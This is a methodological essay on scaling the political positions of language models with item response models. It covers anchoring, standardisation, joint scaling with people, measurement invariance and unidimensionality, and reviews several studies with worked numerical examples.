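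Pinned respondents are easier to interpret because readers may know who they are. *Assessing differences in legislators' revealed preferences* therefore sets two senators from clearly opposite extremes to +1 and −1, and Aldahoul and colleagues use Scalia and Ruth Bader Ginsburg for their scale of justices. But a pinned position has no standard error, so any error in locating the pinned respondents affects everyone else's scores. Suppose that on some underlying scale the two pinned respondents are at −2 and 2, and a language model is at 0.5. Subtracting the midpoint, 0, and dividing by half the distance, 2, gives the model a score of 0.25. If the right-hand respondent casts a few more extreme votes and moves to 3, the midpoint becomes 0.5 and the model's score falls to 0.

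Researchers can also fix the scale through item parameters, and one item is enough. Setting that item's location to 0 and its discrimination to 1 makes zero the position at which a respondent is equally likely to say yes or no to it, and moving one unit to the right of zero raises the chance of a yes from 50% to 73%. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) applies this kind of constraint to a whole test of knowledge questions. In one version of its method, zero is the position at which the log-odds of a correct answer average zero across the items. If all items discriminate equally, this is the average item location. For items at −1, 0 and 1, the average is 0. If the researcher replaces the item at −1 with one at 2, the average becomes 1, and every respondent appears to have moved to the left.

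When the respondents fix the scale, its anchor depends on them rather than on the items. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026) examines a related model in which reviewers with different ideologies rate items. Changing the reviewers' average ideology moved the estimated anchor in the correctly specified model and in three deliberately misspecified ones, but changing the items' average ideology did not.

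Takayama and Shimizu also mention calibrating a bank of items once and then scoring new models against it. New models can't move the zero of such a scale, so it is the natural choice for tracking models over time. The Political Compass works in a similar way, but the people who wrote and weighted the test set its zero, and nobody estimated its weights from a response matrix. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* converts each model's weighted sum into coordinates with a fixed formula from earlier work, so a model's coordinates don't depend on which other models the study includes.

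Artificial extremes are respondents that the researcher constructs. Chumacero, in *Building an Archetype*, had human coders and language models work out how a communist, a libertarian, a conservative and several other stylised figures would have voted on each proposal before a legislature. He then scored real legislators by how often they agreed with each figure. A score of zero means that a legislator never voted as the figure would have. Zero has a different meaning in an item response model, which this method doesn't use. The method doesn't need a real politician at either extreme, but the result depends on who decides what a communist or a libertarian would do.

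### When a new model joins a standardised scale

Suppose three language models have raw positions −1, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation (dividing by the number of models) is 0.82, so their standardised positions are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Adding a fourth model with a raw position of 4 raises the mean to 1 and the standard deviation to 1.87.

| | Raw position | Standardised, three models | Standardised, four models |
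|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −1 | −1.22 | −1.07 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.53 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Model 4 | 4 | | 1.60 |

Model 2's score has moved left, although its answers are the same. Model 3, which was the most right-wing model in the study, now has the score that readers are most likely to interpret as neutral. The distance between neighbouring models in the original three has also shrunk from 1.22 to 0.53, so they look more alike.

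Standardising doesn't change the fit. An item with a raw location of 0 and a raw discrimination of 1.5 has a standardised location of 0 and discrimination of 1.22 in the smaller study, and a standardised location of −0.53 and discrimination of 2.81 in the larger one. Under both standardisations, Model 2 has a 50% chance of saying yes to the item and Model 3 has an 82% chance.

Adding models that aren't extreme can also shift the scores. If the study instead adds nine near-copies of Model 1, the mean falls to −0.75 and the standard deviation to 0.60, so Model 2 moves from 0 to 1.26 and appears well to the right. This could easily happen with a collection of fine-tuned variants of one popular open model.

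Standardising can also hide a change that affects every model. If next year's versions of the original three all move one raw unit to the left, their raw positions are −2, −1 and 0, but their standardised positions are still −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A researcher who standardises each year separately can't detect the shift. Standardising the two years together would reveal it, but only if some items appear in both years.

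The same problem affects claims about a single group of models. When Aldahoul and colleagues scaled language models together with survey respondents, every model scored on the Democratic side of zero. If they had standardised the models' scores separately, some would necessarily have been positive, and a reader could have mistaken the least liberal models for conservative ones.

### Fine-tuned models as anchors

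Wachter and colleagues used language models as their artificial extremes. They fine-tuned a left-wing and a right-wing version of both GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, on texts chosen to reflect US liberal or conservative views. They also gave each version a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every question. The left-wing prompt mentioned social justice, equality and inclusivity, and the right-wing one mentioned individual responsibility, family values, limited government and patriotism. The two untuned models had a prompt that described them only as conversational assistants. The distance between the left and right versions therefore reflects the prompts as well as the training.

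To check the anchors, Wachter and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the models' answers to six prompts from 1 (neutral) to 5 (overt political advocacy). This scale measures how strongly an answer takes sides, but not which side. To measure direction, they coded the answers to 49 items themselves, from strongly left to strongly right. They coded independently, using a codebook, and computed their agreement. However, they acknowledge that they knew which model had produced each answer and what it was supposed to say.

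They then fitted the item response model with mirt, an R package that by default gives positions a standard normal distribution. This default doesn't fix the tuned models' positions, but those models influence the zero and the unit because they make up four of the six models in the sample.

Tuned anchors answer the same items in the same format as the models under study, and they take clear positions, so their answers vary enough for researchers to estimate discriminations. Researchers can also store the anchors' answers and reuse them in later studies. However, the items that best separate the tuned versions get the most weight. If the training texts and prompts emphasise patriotism more than taxation, items on patriotism will tend to define left and right.

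The untuned models lie between the tuned ones. Wachter and colleagues describe the output of the untuned Llama as "overall ideologically balanced" and conclude that off-the-shelf models are less biased than other studies suggest. They also base this conclusion on how often the untuned models refused to answer. A position between the tuned versions is weak evidence of balance, because the procedure almost guarantees it. Training pushes one copy of a model to the left and another to the right. If both pushes work, the original lies between the two copies wherever it started, even if it leaned strongly left.

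When two tuned copies of a model set the ends of the scale, the untuned model's score depends on how strongly the researcher tuned each copy. Aldahoul and colleagues report some results on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 the average strong Republican. Suppose an untuned model is at 0.1 on that scale, close to the strong Democrats, and its tuned versions are at −0.8 and 1.0. The midpoint is then 0.1, so if we pin the tuned versions at −1 and +1, the untuned model scores 0 and looks balanced. If milder training had put the left version at −0.2 instead, the midpoint would be 0.4 and the same untuned model would score −0.5, halfway to the left-wing extreme, although it hadn't changed.

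Wachter and colleagues write in their limitations that their tool measures bias relative to the tuned models and that the choice of these models strongly affects the outcome. They call the work a pilot study and recommend that the field agree on a core set of such models for calibration. A shared set would make results from different studies comparable by giving them the same midpoint, but it wouldn't make that midpoint neutral. The study does support relative claims, for example that the untuned Llama gave less right-wing answers than its right-tuned version.

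### From "near zero" to "neutral"

A model with a score near zero is close to whatever defines the zero, such as the average model in the sample or the midpoint between two justices. We can conclude that the model is neutral only if we assume that this reference is neutral. The answers can't support that assumption, however many items and models a study includes, because shifting the whole scale leaves the likelihood unchanged.

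The position at which a respondent is as likely to give the right-wing answer as the left-wing one depends on how extreme the proposals in the items are. It would be a natural centre for the scale only if the set of items were neutral, and choosing a neutral set requires a prior idea of where the centre is.

Using human respondents to set the zero still leaves several possible centres. On the scale from strong Democrats at 0 to strong Republicans at 1, the median voter is near 0.30, while the midpoint between the two partisan groups is 0.5. A language model at 0.4 is therefore to the right of the median voter but to the left of the midpoint. Calling a model "moderate" also has no clear meaning without a stated comparison group. Aldahoul and colleagues found that most models looked quite moderate beside Supreme Court justices and strikingly liberal beside voters, although the models answered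 different questions in a different role in each case, so the comparison group wasn't the only thing that changed.

A defensible reference point therefore needs a named group and a date. Barmettler compares models with 184 politicians from the six major parties who won seats in the Swiss National Council in October 2023 and had completed the Smartvote questionnaire. Anyone can check who they are, and the group covers most of the 200-seat chamber. The reference point could still be the group's average or its median. The right-wing SVP has 58 of the 184 members and pulls the average towards its position. The median depends only on the order of the members, and if the parties line up from left to right without overlapping, it falls within the centrist Die Mitte. An election that gave the SVP fewer seats could move the average without any politician or language model changing an answer. The choice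 of questions also matters. Barmettler left out eight questions on budget allocation that didn't fit the method, and notes that left and right often differ most sharply on fiscal policy.

The researcher also has to justify the choice of reference group. The median voter is a sensible reference for measuring how far a model's answers are from those of the public it serves, but a poor one for testing whether the model treats parties evenly, because the median voter may be much closer to one party than to the other. A model used in several countries can't match the median voter in all of them if those medians differ. Reporting the distance to two or three plausible references would show readers whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

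The distance also needs a standard error that accounts for uncertainty in both the model's position and the reference's. Failing to distinguish a model from the reference isn't evidence that the two are close. With only three answers, for example, the interval for the respondent at 0.62 easily includes zero. To claim that a model is close to the median voter, a researcher should say in advance what counts as close, such as within 0.2 units, and then show that the whole interval for the difference lies inside that range.

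Even a precise result supports only a claim such as "this model's answers place it close to the median US voter of 2022". Calling the model neutral adds the judgement that a model ought to express the median voter's views. The narrower claim also holds only if the items work the same way for voters and language models.

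## Putting language models and people on one scale

A researcher can claim that a language model is near the median voter only if both are on the same scale. The usual method is joint scaling, which puts the answers of people and language models into one response matrix and estimates all the positions together. The 2PL then gives each item the same discrimination a and location b for all respondents. This is justified only under measurement invariance, the condition that an item has the same response function in every group of respondents.

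In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) use Meredith's 1993 definition of measurement invariance, under which the distribution of answers among respondents with the same trait value doesn't depend on their group. They regard this as a necessary condition for any valid comparison between populations. An item shows differential item functioning when it violates this condition, so that respondents with the same trait value answer it differently depending on their group.

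### A bill that works differently for a model

Suppose Congress votes on a Public Lands Improvement Act that would open public land to drilling. Legislators know who sponsored the bill and what their party leaders want, so it separates left from right sharply, with a = 2 and b = 0. A language model is given only the title, which contains a topic and a pleasant-sounding word but no hint of party. Most models answer yes regardless of their other answers, so for them a = 0.5 and b = −2.

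| Position | Legislator's chance of a yes | Model's chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Suppose a researcher scores the models on many bills of this kind, using the legislators' parameters. The model at −1 answers yes 62% of the time, as a legislator at 0.25 would, so it scores 0.25 and looks slightly conservative. The model at 1 scores 0.75. The models are two units apart, but their scores differ by only half a unit and both are right of centre. If only half the bills behave this way and the rest are invariant, the model at −1 still scores about −0.26.

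*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* shows how much the missing party cue can matter. The researchers asked models to vote on parliamentary motions from the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, first with no party named and then with the same motions attributed to each party in turn. Most models supported fewer motions when the prompt attributed them to right-conservative or far-right parties, such as the PVV in the Netherlands or Vox in Spain, and the drop was large for GPT-4o-mini in all three countries. Llama 2 7B tended to support more motions whichever party the prompt named. For these models, adding a party's name to a motion makes it a different item. Members of parliament normally know whose motion they are voting on, and giving the models the real sponsor's name would probably have moved many of them further left.

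### Whose answers determine the item parameters

In a joint scaling, the larger group mostly determines the item parameters a and b. Aldahoul and colleagues scaled 41 language models together with the 60,000 participants in the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a US election survey, so the models made up 0.07% of the respondents. If people split evenly on an item and all 41 models gave the same answer, the overall split would move from 50% to about 50.03%, and the item parameters would hardly change.

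Summary measures of fit wouldn't reveal the problem either. With 46 questions, the language models supply 1,886 of about 2.8 million answers. A statistical model that predicted every human answer correctly and every language model's answer wrongly would still be right 99.9% of the time. Researchers who scale people and language models together should therefore report the fit for language models separately.

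By contrast, Aldahoul and colleagues scaled 40 models with 16 Supreme Court justices, so models were 71% of the respondents. Of the 1,749 cases, 305 had no recorded votes by individual justices, so only the models' answers determined the parameters for those cases. Fixing the positions of Antonin Scalia and Ruth Bader Ginsburg sets the scale's direction and unit, but it doesn't ensure that a case that separates the models also separates the justices.

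Political scientists earlier debated whether voters and legislators could be compared on one scale. To find out whether members of Congress are more extreme than the voters they represent, researchers asked survey participants how they would vote on bills that Congress had already voted on, then scaled both groups together. Lewis and Tausanovitch (2013), in *When Does Joint Scaling Allow for Direct Comparisons of Preferences?*, tested the assumption that item parameters are the same for both groups by letting them differ, and found evidence against it. Jessee (2016), in *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites on the Same Scale?*, argued that the comparison depends on which group's answers define the scale, and that in a pooled analysis it is usually the citizens' answers, because there are more citizens.

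Their objection applies more strongly to language models. Like a citizen, a language model that answers a one-sentence summary of a bill lacks the legislator's information about amendments and party strategy. But citizens and legislators at least share a political system and often a party, which a model does not. One remedy is to estimate the item parameters from one group alone, score everyone with them, and then repeat this with the other group's parameters. If a model's position relative to people stays the same, the comparison doesn't depend on which group defined the scale. With 60,000 voters, using the voters' parameters gives almost the same result as the joint scaling. Estimating the parameters from the models is hard because there are only a few dozen of them.

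### The same models beside legislators, justices and voters

The 2026 revision of Aldahoul and colleagues' paper is the most extensive attempt so far to place language models among political actors. It consists of three separate scalings.

| | Legislators | Justices | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,221 floor votes since 2007 | 1,749 cases, 2006 to 2026 | 46 survey questions from 2022 |
| People | 1,327 | 16 | 60,000 |
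| Language models | 42 | 40 | 41 |
| Role in the prompt | Member of the House | Supreme Court judge | US voter |
| Permitted answers | Yay, nay, abstain | Side A, side B, neither | Support, oppose |
| Method | W-NOMINATE in two dimensions | Bayesian item response model in one dimension | First principal component |

Each prompt began by telling the model to pretend. For bills, it said that the Speaker of the House had put a bill or resolution to a vote, described the vote and asked for one of the three answers. The answers' wording varied a little between court cases and between survey questions. Aldahoul and colleagues left out committee and procedural votes because they found it much harder to give a model enough context to decide those consistently. This implies that a bare description can omit what a legislator knows.

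When placed on the same scale as legislators, the models covered nearly the whole range between the two parties on the first dimension, and as a group they were to the left of the typical Republican. The paper links the second dimension to civil rights and social justice, but its account of that dimension seems inconsistent. It describes the positive end as conservative, then places most models well above the Republicans and calls them liberal.

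Every model was to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, and the most liberal models were to the left of Ketanji Brown Jackson. These positions call for caution because the same scale puts Kennedy, for years the Court's swing vote, to the right of Neil Gorsuch, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett. The three newer justices have voted on fewer of the cases, so the prior pulls their estimates more strongly towards zero. The models also make up a large share of the respondents, which may have distorted the item estimates.

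The component that defines the survey scale explains 32% of the variation in the answers. The scale runs from about −5 to +5, with strong Democrats averaging −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Even the most conservative models were more liberal than the average woman in the survey and only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. The most liberal models were well to the left of the average strong Democrat.

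The order of the models also changed from scale to scale. The table lists some of the models that Aldahoul and colleagues name as being at one end of the group. A dash means that they don't name the model on that scale.

| Model | Beside legislators | Beside justices | Beside voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5 Turbo | Most conservative | Nearest the centre | Most liberal |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | Most conservative | Nearest the centre | – |
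| Nemotron 3 120B | – | Nearest the centre | Most liberal |
| Phi 3.5 MoE | Most liberal | – | Most conservative |
| Calme 3.3 3B | Most liberal | Most liberal | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Most liberal | Most liberal | – |

GLM 5 Turbo is thus one of the most conservative models on the congressional scale and one of the most liberal on the electorate scale, and the reverse is roughly true of Phi 3.5 MoE. A different zero or unit can't explain this, because neither changes the order of the models. Reversing the direction of one scale could, but neither is reversed, since Republican respondents are to the right of Democratic ones on both.

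### What the prompt checks cover

Aldahoul and colleagues set the software to minimise randomness and repeated the questions. Median agreement between repetitions was above 0.95 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Changing the order of the answer options reduced agreement more, especially on bills, where kappa fell to 0.23 for DeepSeek 2 Lite and slightly below zero for Llama 3.2 1B. The tests covered 31 models, but not GLM 5 Turbo.

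They also asked the models the survey questions using five other prompts. Three kept the voter role and changed the verb, for example from "pretend" to "imagine". One dropped the role and asked only for support or opposition, and one told the model to answer as a language model. For the 33 models that took a side on at least half the questions under every prompt, average agreement with the original answers was 0.77 for the rewordings, 0.72 without the role and 0.62 when answering as a language model. Including the other models lowers these averages to 0.67, 0.62 and 0.53. Agreement varied widely between models. On the rewordings, it was 0.96 for GPT-4o and 0.52 for Falcon 3.

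The averages for the 33 models support the conclusion that the voter role doesn't create the liberal lean by itself. They provide no evidence about the two models that changed places, GLM 5 Turbo and Phi 3.5 MoE, because neither is among the 33. GLM 5 Turbo took a side on 19% of the questions under the reworded voter prompts and on none without the role. The alternative prompts also all concern the survey, and none asks a model to respond to a survey question as a legislator or to a bill as a voter.

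### Four explanations for the change in order

The role may be responsible, since a model may associate members of the House with positions that it doesn't associate with ordinary voters. But the models' order looks similar beside legislators and beside justices, even though those roles differ. The role can explain this only if the legislator and justice roles affect the models in a similar way, and differently from the voter role.

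The items also differ. The survey covers eight issue areas, while the bills cover whatever reached the floor of Congress. If a model leans left on some issues and right on others, its estimated position depends on the mix of topics. In the survey, GLM 5 Turbo was to the left of the average strong Democrat on government spending and to the right of the average strong Republican on immigration. More items on immigration and fewer on spending would move its estimated position to the right, even if its answers on each issue stayed the same.

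The methods differ as well as the items. W-NOMINATE and principal components use different curves, and W-NOMINATE also estimates a second dimension that can account for some of the disagreement. A simpler analysis of the 118th Congress by Aldahoul and colleagues suggests that the choice of method affects where a model is placed. They computed how often each model agreed with the Democrats and with the Republicans, and found Llama 3.2 among the most Republican-leaning models, while W-NOMINATE puts Llama 3.2 1B among the most liberal. The method isn't the only possible cause, because the two analyses cover different sets of votes, and Llama 3.2 1B's answers to bills depended on the order of the options more than any other model's.

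Finally, the bills and cases may not work the same way for models as for the people who voted on them. Aldahoul and colleagues come close to this explanation when they write that the ideological direction of a bill or a case is rarely obvious from its text. Their evidence is a measure of how evenly a model's votes split between the two sides. They code each vote as +1 if it matches the Republican majority and −1 if it matches the Democratic one, and take the variance, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a model that always takes the same side. The median model scored 0.99 on court cases, a split of about 55 to 45, and 0.66 on bills, about 79 to 21. On the survey, where they coded answers as conservative or liberal, the average variance was 0.60, or about 82 to 18. That is close to the figure for bills, although Aldahoul and colleagues call the votes on both bills and cases essentially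 evenly split and contrast them with the survey. So the evidence that models can't recognise the political direction of an item is strong for court cases and much weaker for legislation.

The existing data can't separate these explanations, because the role, the items, the method and the balance of people and models all change from one scale to the next. A study could vary them one at a time. Asking every model the 46 survey questions in all three roles would isolate the effect of the role. Fitting the same one-dimensional 2PL to all three response matrices would isolate the effect of the method. Aldahoul and colleagues have already fitted a 2PL to the survey answers, but to study how consistent respondents are. If the order still changed after both steps, the items would be responsible, through either their mix of topics or a failure of invariance.

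Until someone does this, a model's rank on one of these scales is poor evidence of its rank on another. For voters, the comparison between groups is more reliable than the ranking of individual models, because all 41 models fall on the Democratic side of zero and survey questions usually make clear what the respondent is supporting.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Aldahoul and colleagues also used the survey scale to study where the liberal lean comes from. A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers then tune it to follow instructions, using example answers and human ratings. The researchers compared the base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They asked each version every survey question ten times, five with "support" listed first and five with "oppose" first. They then took its most frequent answer to each question and scored these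 answers on a principal component estimated from the human participants alone.

On the 2022 questions, the Falcon and Qwen base models were within about a point of respondents who identify with neither party, while the Llama base model was already at −1.73. After tuning, all three were close to −2.75, compared with an average of −3.06 for strong Democrats. Qwen shifted by 3.4 points, Falcon by 2.9 and Llama by 1.0. On the 2024 questions, they shifted in the same direction by 3.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points, respectively. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces the lean or substantially amplifies it.

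Another reading, which again depends on invariance, is that tuning changed how well the models handle the question format and not their positions. Base models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, and such a mix puts a respondent near the centre whatever produced it. Suppose a base model's position is −2, but it handles the format badly, so that an item with b = 0 has a discrimination of 0.3 for the model and 1.5 for people. The model's log-odds of a conservative answer are 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6, a probability of 35%. Scoring the model with the human discrimination puts it at −0.6/1.5 = −0.4. If tuning only taught the model to handle the format, raising its discrimination to 1.5, its score would fall to −2 with no change in position.

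The base models weren't answering at random, because their most frequent answers agreed more than 85% of the time across the two option orders. The researchers excluded a fourth family, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose the first option. Tuned models gave more liberal answers than base models, but the experiment can't show how much of that shift is a change in what the model favours and how much is a change in how closely its answers follow what it favours.

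### Placing models on a map of European parties

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* uses existing scales from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey instead of estimating a new one. In that survey, political scientists rate European parties on an economic left-right axis and on GAL-TAN, which runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. The models voted on 2,701 Dutch motions from 2022 to 2024, 10,584 Norwegian motions from 2018 to 2024 and 2,480 Spanish initiatives from 2016 to 2025. The prompt included only the part of each motion that proposes action, without the arguments for it, and did not assign the models a role.

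A partial least squares regression converts votes into coordinates. It finds weighted sums of the parties' votes that vary as closely as possible with the experts' ratings, then uses a regression to convert those sums into the two coordinates. The researchers apply the same weights to each language model's votes, so the models don't affect the map. Ridge regression, used as an alternative, put the models in very similar places.

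The researchers tested the map by leaving out one party at a time and predicting its coordinates from the others. They report that votes account for between 81% and 97% of the variance in the expert ratings. This result is not conclusive, because there are only nine Norwegian, ten Spanish and fifteen Dutch parties, and one of the Dutch parties, JA21, has no expert rating.

A crude rule can do as well with so few parties. Suppose an invented parliament has four left-wing parties at 2, 3, 3 and 4 on a ten-point scale and five right-wing parties at 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. Predicting each party's position as the average of the other parties in its bloc recovers 86% of the variance, using only which bloc each party votes with. A high figure therefore shows that votes distinguish left-wing parties from right-wing ones, but it is weak evidence that the map can place a respondent between the blocs, where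 the language models mostly ended up.

The held-out case in the test is also always a party, and language models may vote in ways that no party does. Nine parties can differ in at most eight independent directions, even across thousands of motions. The regression is fitted only to those directions, so it ignores everything else in a model's voting record. A model that supported some motions because of their wording would still get a pair of coordinates, with no sign that the map doesn't apply to it. If motions from the left and the right roughly balance, a model that votes at random is placed in the middle, as it is under NOMINATE.

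In the Dutch results, the map and the voting records suggest different positions for the models. On the map, the models score about 5 to 6 on the cultural axis, close to moderate or mildly traditional parties such as the Christian Democrats, while the progressive parties score about 1 to 2. But when the researchers counted how often each model voted with each party, agreement was highest with left-wing and progressive parties, including GroenLinks-PvdA and the Party for the Animals. A model could produce both results if it voted with the progressive parties more often than with any others, but far less reliably than those parties vote with each other.

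In Spain the models fall almost on a straight line across the map. Since the map is linear, this would happen if the models' voting records differed mainly in one respect. That could be ideology, but it could equally be how readily each model votes in favour. Plotting the models' positions against their share of votes in favour would help tell the two apart.

Rewording the voting prompt for the Dutch and Norwegian motions changed individual votes, mostly for the smaller models, but not the overall pattern. The broad finding that models vote more with the left than with the right has support from all three countries and doesn't depend on the regression. The models' exact coordinates are much less certain.

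### Testing the items

A researcher can test whether an item functions differently for people and language models by fitting the 2PL twice. In the first fit, the two groups share all item parameters. In the second, the tested item has a separate a and b for the language models. If the second fit raises the log-likelihood by more than about 3, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

The test has to assume that the other items are invariant. Suppose every item's location were one unit higher for models than for people. The log-odds for a model would be a(θ − b − 1), which equals a((θ − 1) − b), the same as if the items were invariant and every model stood one unit further left. Response data cannot distinguish the two cases. The researcher therefore needs anchor items that work the same way in both groups, and has to defend the choice with arguments about their content. Plainly worded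 proposals, such as a ban on assault rifles, are better candidates than bill titles.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), a study of how language models do on translated tests of ability, doesn't run the classical test, which requires groups matched on ability, because the language of a test affects how well models do overall. It instead checks whether the items' estimated parameters have the same rank order in each language. The same check could compare people with models. If the survey questions that best separate liberal from conservative voters aren't the ones that best separate the models, using one set of discriminations for both is hard to defend.

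The small number of models limits either approach. If 41 independent models stand at a position where half of the voters say yes to a question, the models' share of yes answers has a standard error of 8 percentage points. Testing 46 questions requires a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, and under the Bonferroni correction the models' share would have to differ from the voters' by about 26 points for the test to flag a question. If similarities within model families reduce the 41 models to the equivalent of 12 independent ones, the gap would have to be 47 points. A test that flags no questions would therefore be weak evidence of invariance.

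More answers are available for personality questionnaires, and models' answers to these often lack the structure found in people's answers. Factor analysis estimates a loading for each item, which corresponds to the discrimination in the 2PL. If a questionnaire measures the same traits in models and people, the same items should load together in both. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, summarises earlier work in which they did not. Models tended to agree with statements regardless of content, their answers didn't form the five blocks of the Big Five personality traits, and the human factor model fitted badly even where the scales looked reliable.

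Contreras then wrote 300 items about the behaviour of language models, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models. The answers formed five factors that reappeared when he split the runs in half. None of the factors correlated significantly with a Big Five trait after correction for multiple tests. However, the largest correlation was 0.53, with a 95% interval of about 0.17 to 0.77 given 25 models, so the factors may still overlap somewhat with human traits.

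Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared factor structures directly. They had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires while playing the part of real Lithuanian employees, then compared the models' loadings on a work engagement scale with those from the employees' own answers. Loadings on such a scale tend to be similar in size, so two sets can look alike even if the items don't correspond. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the items and measured how much similarity remained. For 10 of the models, the match with the human loadings was no better than after shuffling, while for the other 27 it was better. The models were impersonating particular people, which is a different task from answering as a generic voter.

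None of this evidence concerns political items, and ideology might carry over from people to models better than personality does, because the texts that models learn from describe at length which opinions go together. Sühr and colleagues would still put the burden of proof on whoever makes the comparison. They note that similar averages for models and people prove little, because on a questionnaire that words half its items in reverse, a respondent who always picks the same option scores near the middle, as many people do. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid part of this objection by defining ideology in terms of behaviour, without making claims about inner traits. The comparison still requires invariance, because a senator and a model with the same score may have different chances of supporting the next bill.

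## Whether one dimension is enough

Even if every item works the same way for people and language models, one number may describe a respondent badly. A respondent who is right-wing on taxes and left-wing on abortion has no obvious place on a left-right scale, but the 2PL still assigns them a single position.

### A property of items and respondents together

A set of items is unidimensional in a population of respondents if one number θ per respondent accounts for all the systematic differences in their answers. More exactly, among respondents with the same θ, the probability of any pattern of answers is the product of the probabilities of the separate answers. The items have more than one dimension in that population if respondents with the same θ still differ systematically, for example if those who take the right-wing side on one tax question usually take it on the next.

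Unidimensionality has to be defined for a particular population. Suppose each respondent has an economic position E, which determines the answers to economic items, and a social position S, which determines the answers to social items. If a party system sorts legislators so thoroughly that E equals S for every one of them, all the items depend on the same number and are unidimensional. In a group where E and S vary separately, the same items have two dimensions.

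Most groups fall in between. If E and S each have a variance of one and their correlation is r, the best single line through the respondents captures (1 + |r|)/2 of the variation in the two positions. This share is 95% when r is 0.9 and 60% when r is 0.2. It is 80% when r is −0.6, but the line then runs from respondents who are economically left and socially right to those who are economically right and socially left. A 2PL fitted to that group would give the economic and social items discriminations of opposite sign.

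A single dimension may fit US legislators' votes on a set of bills well, while language models' responses to the same bills fit a different dimension or no single dimension. If people make up nearly all the respondents in a joint scaling, their responses will determine the dimension on which the models are placed.

### Offsetting answers on a single scale

Suppose every item in a quiz has a = 1 and b = 0, and a language model gives the right-wing answer to every economic item and the left-wing answer to every social item. Because the items have identical parameters, the model's maximum-likelihood position is the logarithm of the ratio of right-wing to left-wing answers. Here that is the ratio of economic to social items, so the model's position depends on the quiz's mix of topics. A consistent centrist, who is equally likely to give either answer to any item, is at 0 on average whatever the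 mix.

| Economic items | Social items | The language model's position | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 5 | 1.10 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 15 | −1.10 | 0.52 |

The language model looks like a centrist in the first quiz and right-wing in the second, where its 95% interval, from 0.09 to 2.11, excludes zero. Doubling the second quiz to 30 economic and 10 social items leaves the estimated position at 1.10 and cuts the standard error to 0.37, so a longer quiz only makes the misleading estimate look more certain.

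At θ = 0 every answer has a probability of one half, so all patterns of 20 answers are equally likely, and checking how probable this respondent's answers were doesn't reveal the problem. The researcher can see it only by grouping the items by topic. If someone at θ = 0 gives ten right-wing answers, the chance that all ten fall on the ten economic items is 1 in 184,756.

A one-dimensional model can fit a group well overall and still fit some of its members poorly. In *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, Gerrish and Blei (2012) fitted such a model to votes in the US House from 2009 and 2010, and it classified 98% of them correctly. It classified only 80.0% correctly for Ron Paul, a Republican who consistently opposed American military engagements abroad, and 83.3% for Baron Hill, a Democrat who supported gun rights and opposed adoption by same-sex couples. Both men voted consistently within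 each policy area, but the model gives such legislators what Gerrish and Blei call "muted positions" on the left-right spectrum.

### Positions by issue

Aldahoul and colleagues also scored each language model separately on the eight topics of the 2022 survey, on a scale where the average strong Democrat is 0 and the average strong Republican is 1. The table compares two of the models with the median voter. The last row is the simple average of the eight scores.

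| Topic | Median voter | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Phi 3.5 MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.39 | 0.49 | −0.21 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | 0.43 | 1.13 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Climate | 0.14 | 0.13 | −0.65 |
| Police | 0.43 | 0.19 | 1.45 |
| Government spending | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Executive orders | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.15 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

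Claude 4.5 Haiku and Phi 3.5 MoE have almost the same average, and both are among the three most conservative models on the single scale for the whole survey. But Claude falls between the strong Democrat and strong Republican benchmarks on every topic, while Phi is more conservative than the strong Republicans on guns and policing and more liberal than the strong Democrats on climate and healthcare. Phi's pattern also appeared on the 2024 questions, where it scored 1.63 on guns and policing and −0.28 on climate.

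The differences can affect which models researchers choose. For a persuasion experiment, Aldahoul and colleagues chose Phi 4, Grok 4.3 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet as conservative-leaning models on gun control, but GLM 5 Turbo and Claude 4.5 Haiku on immigration.

The scores for single topics are coarse, though, because each topic has only four to eight questions. On healthcare, 32 of the 39 models in the breakdown have the same score, −0.21, presumably because they gave the same answers. The benchmarks may also make models look more extreme than they are. Aldahoul and colleagues report that roughly half of all the positions are to the left of the average strong Democrat, but many strong Democrats could be too. If strong Democrats gave the liberal answer to each of four unrelated questions 85% of the time, they would average 3.4 liberal answers. Anyone who gave four would then be to the left of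 the average, including 52% of strong Democrats.

Far fewer positions, only about 3%, are to the right of the average strong Republican. In the 2022 breakdown, 10 of the 39 models have at least one such position, and all ten also have at least one to the left of the average strong Democrat. These ten fit the claim in the paper's abstract that moderate overall scores are the net result of strongly partisan positions in opposite directions. The other 29 mostly have a mix of liberal positions and positions between the parties.

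### Two kinds of moderate

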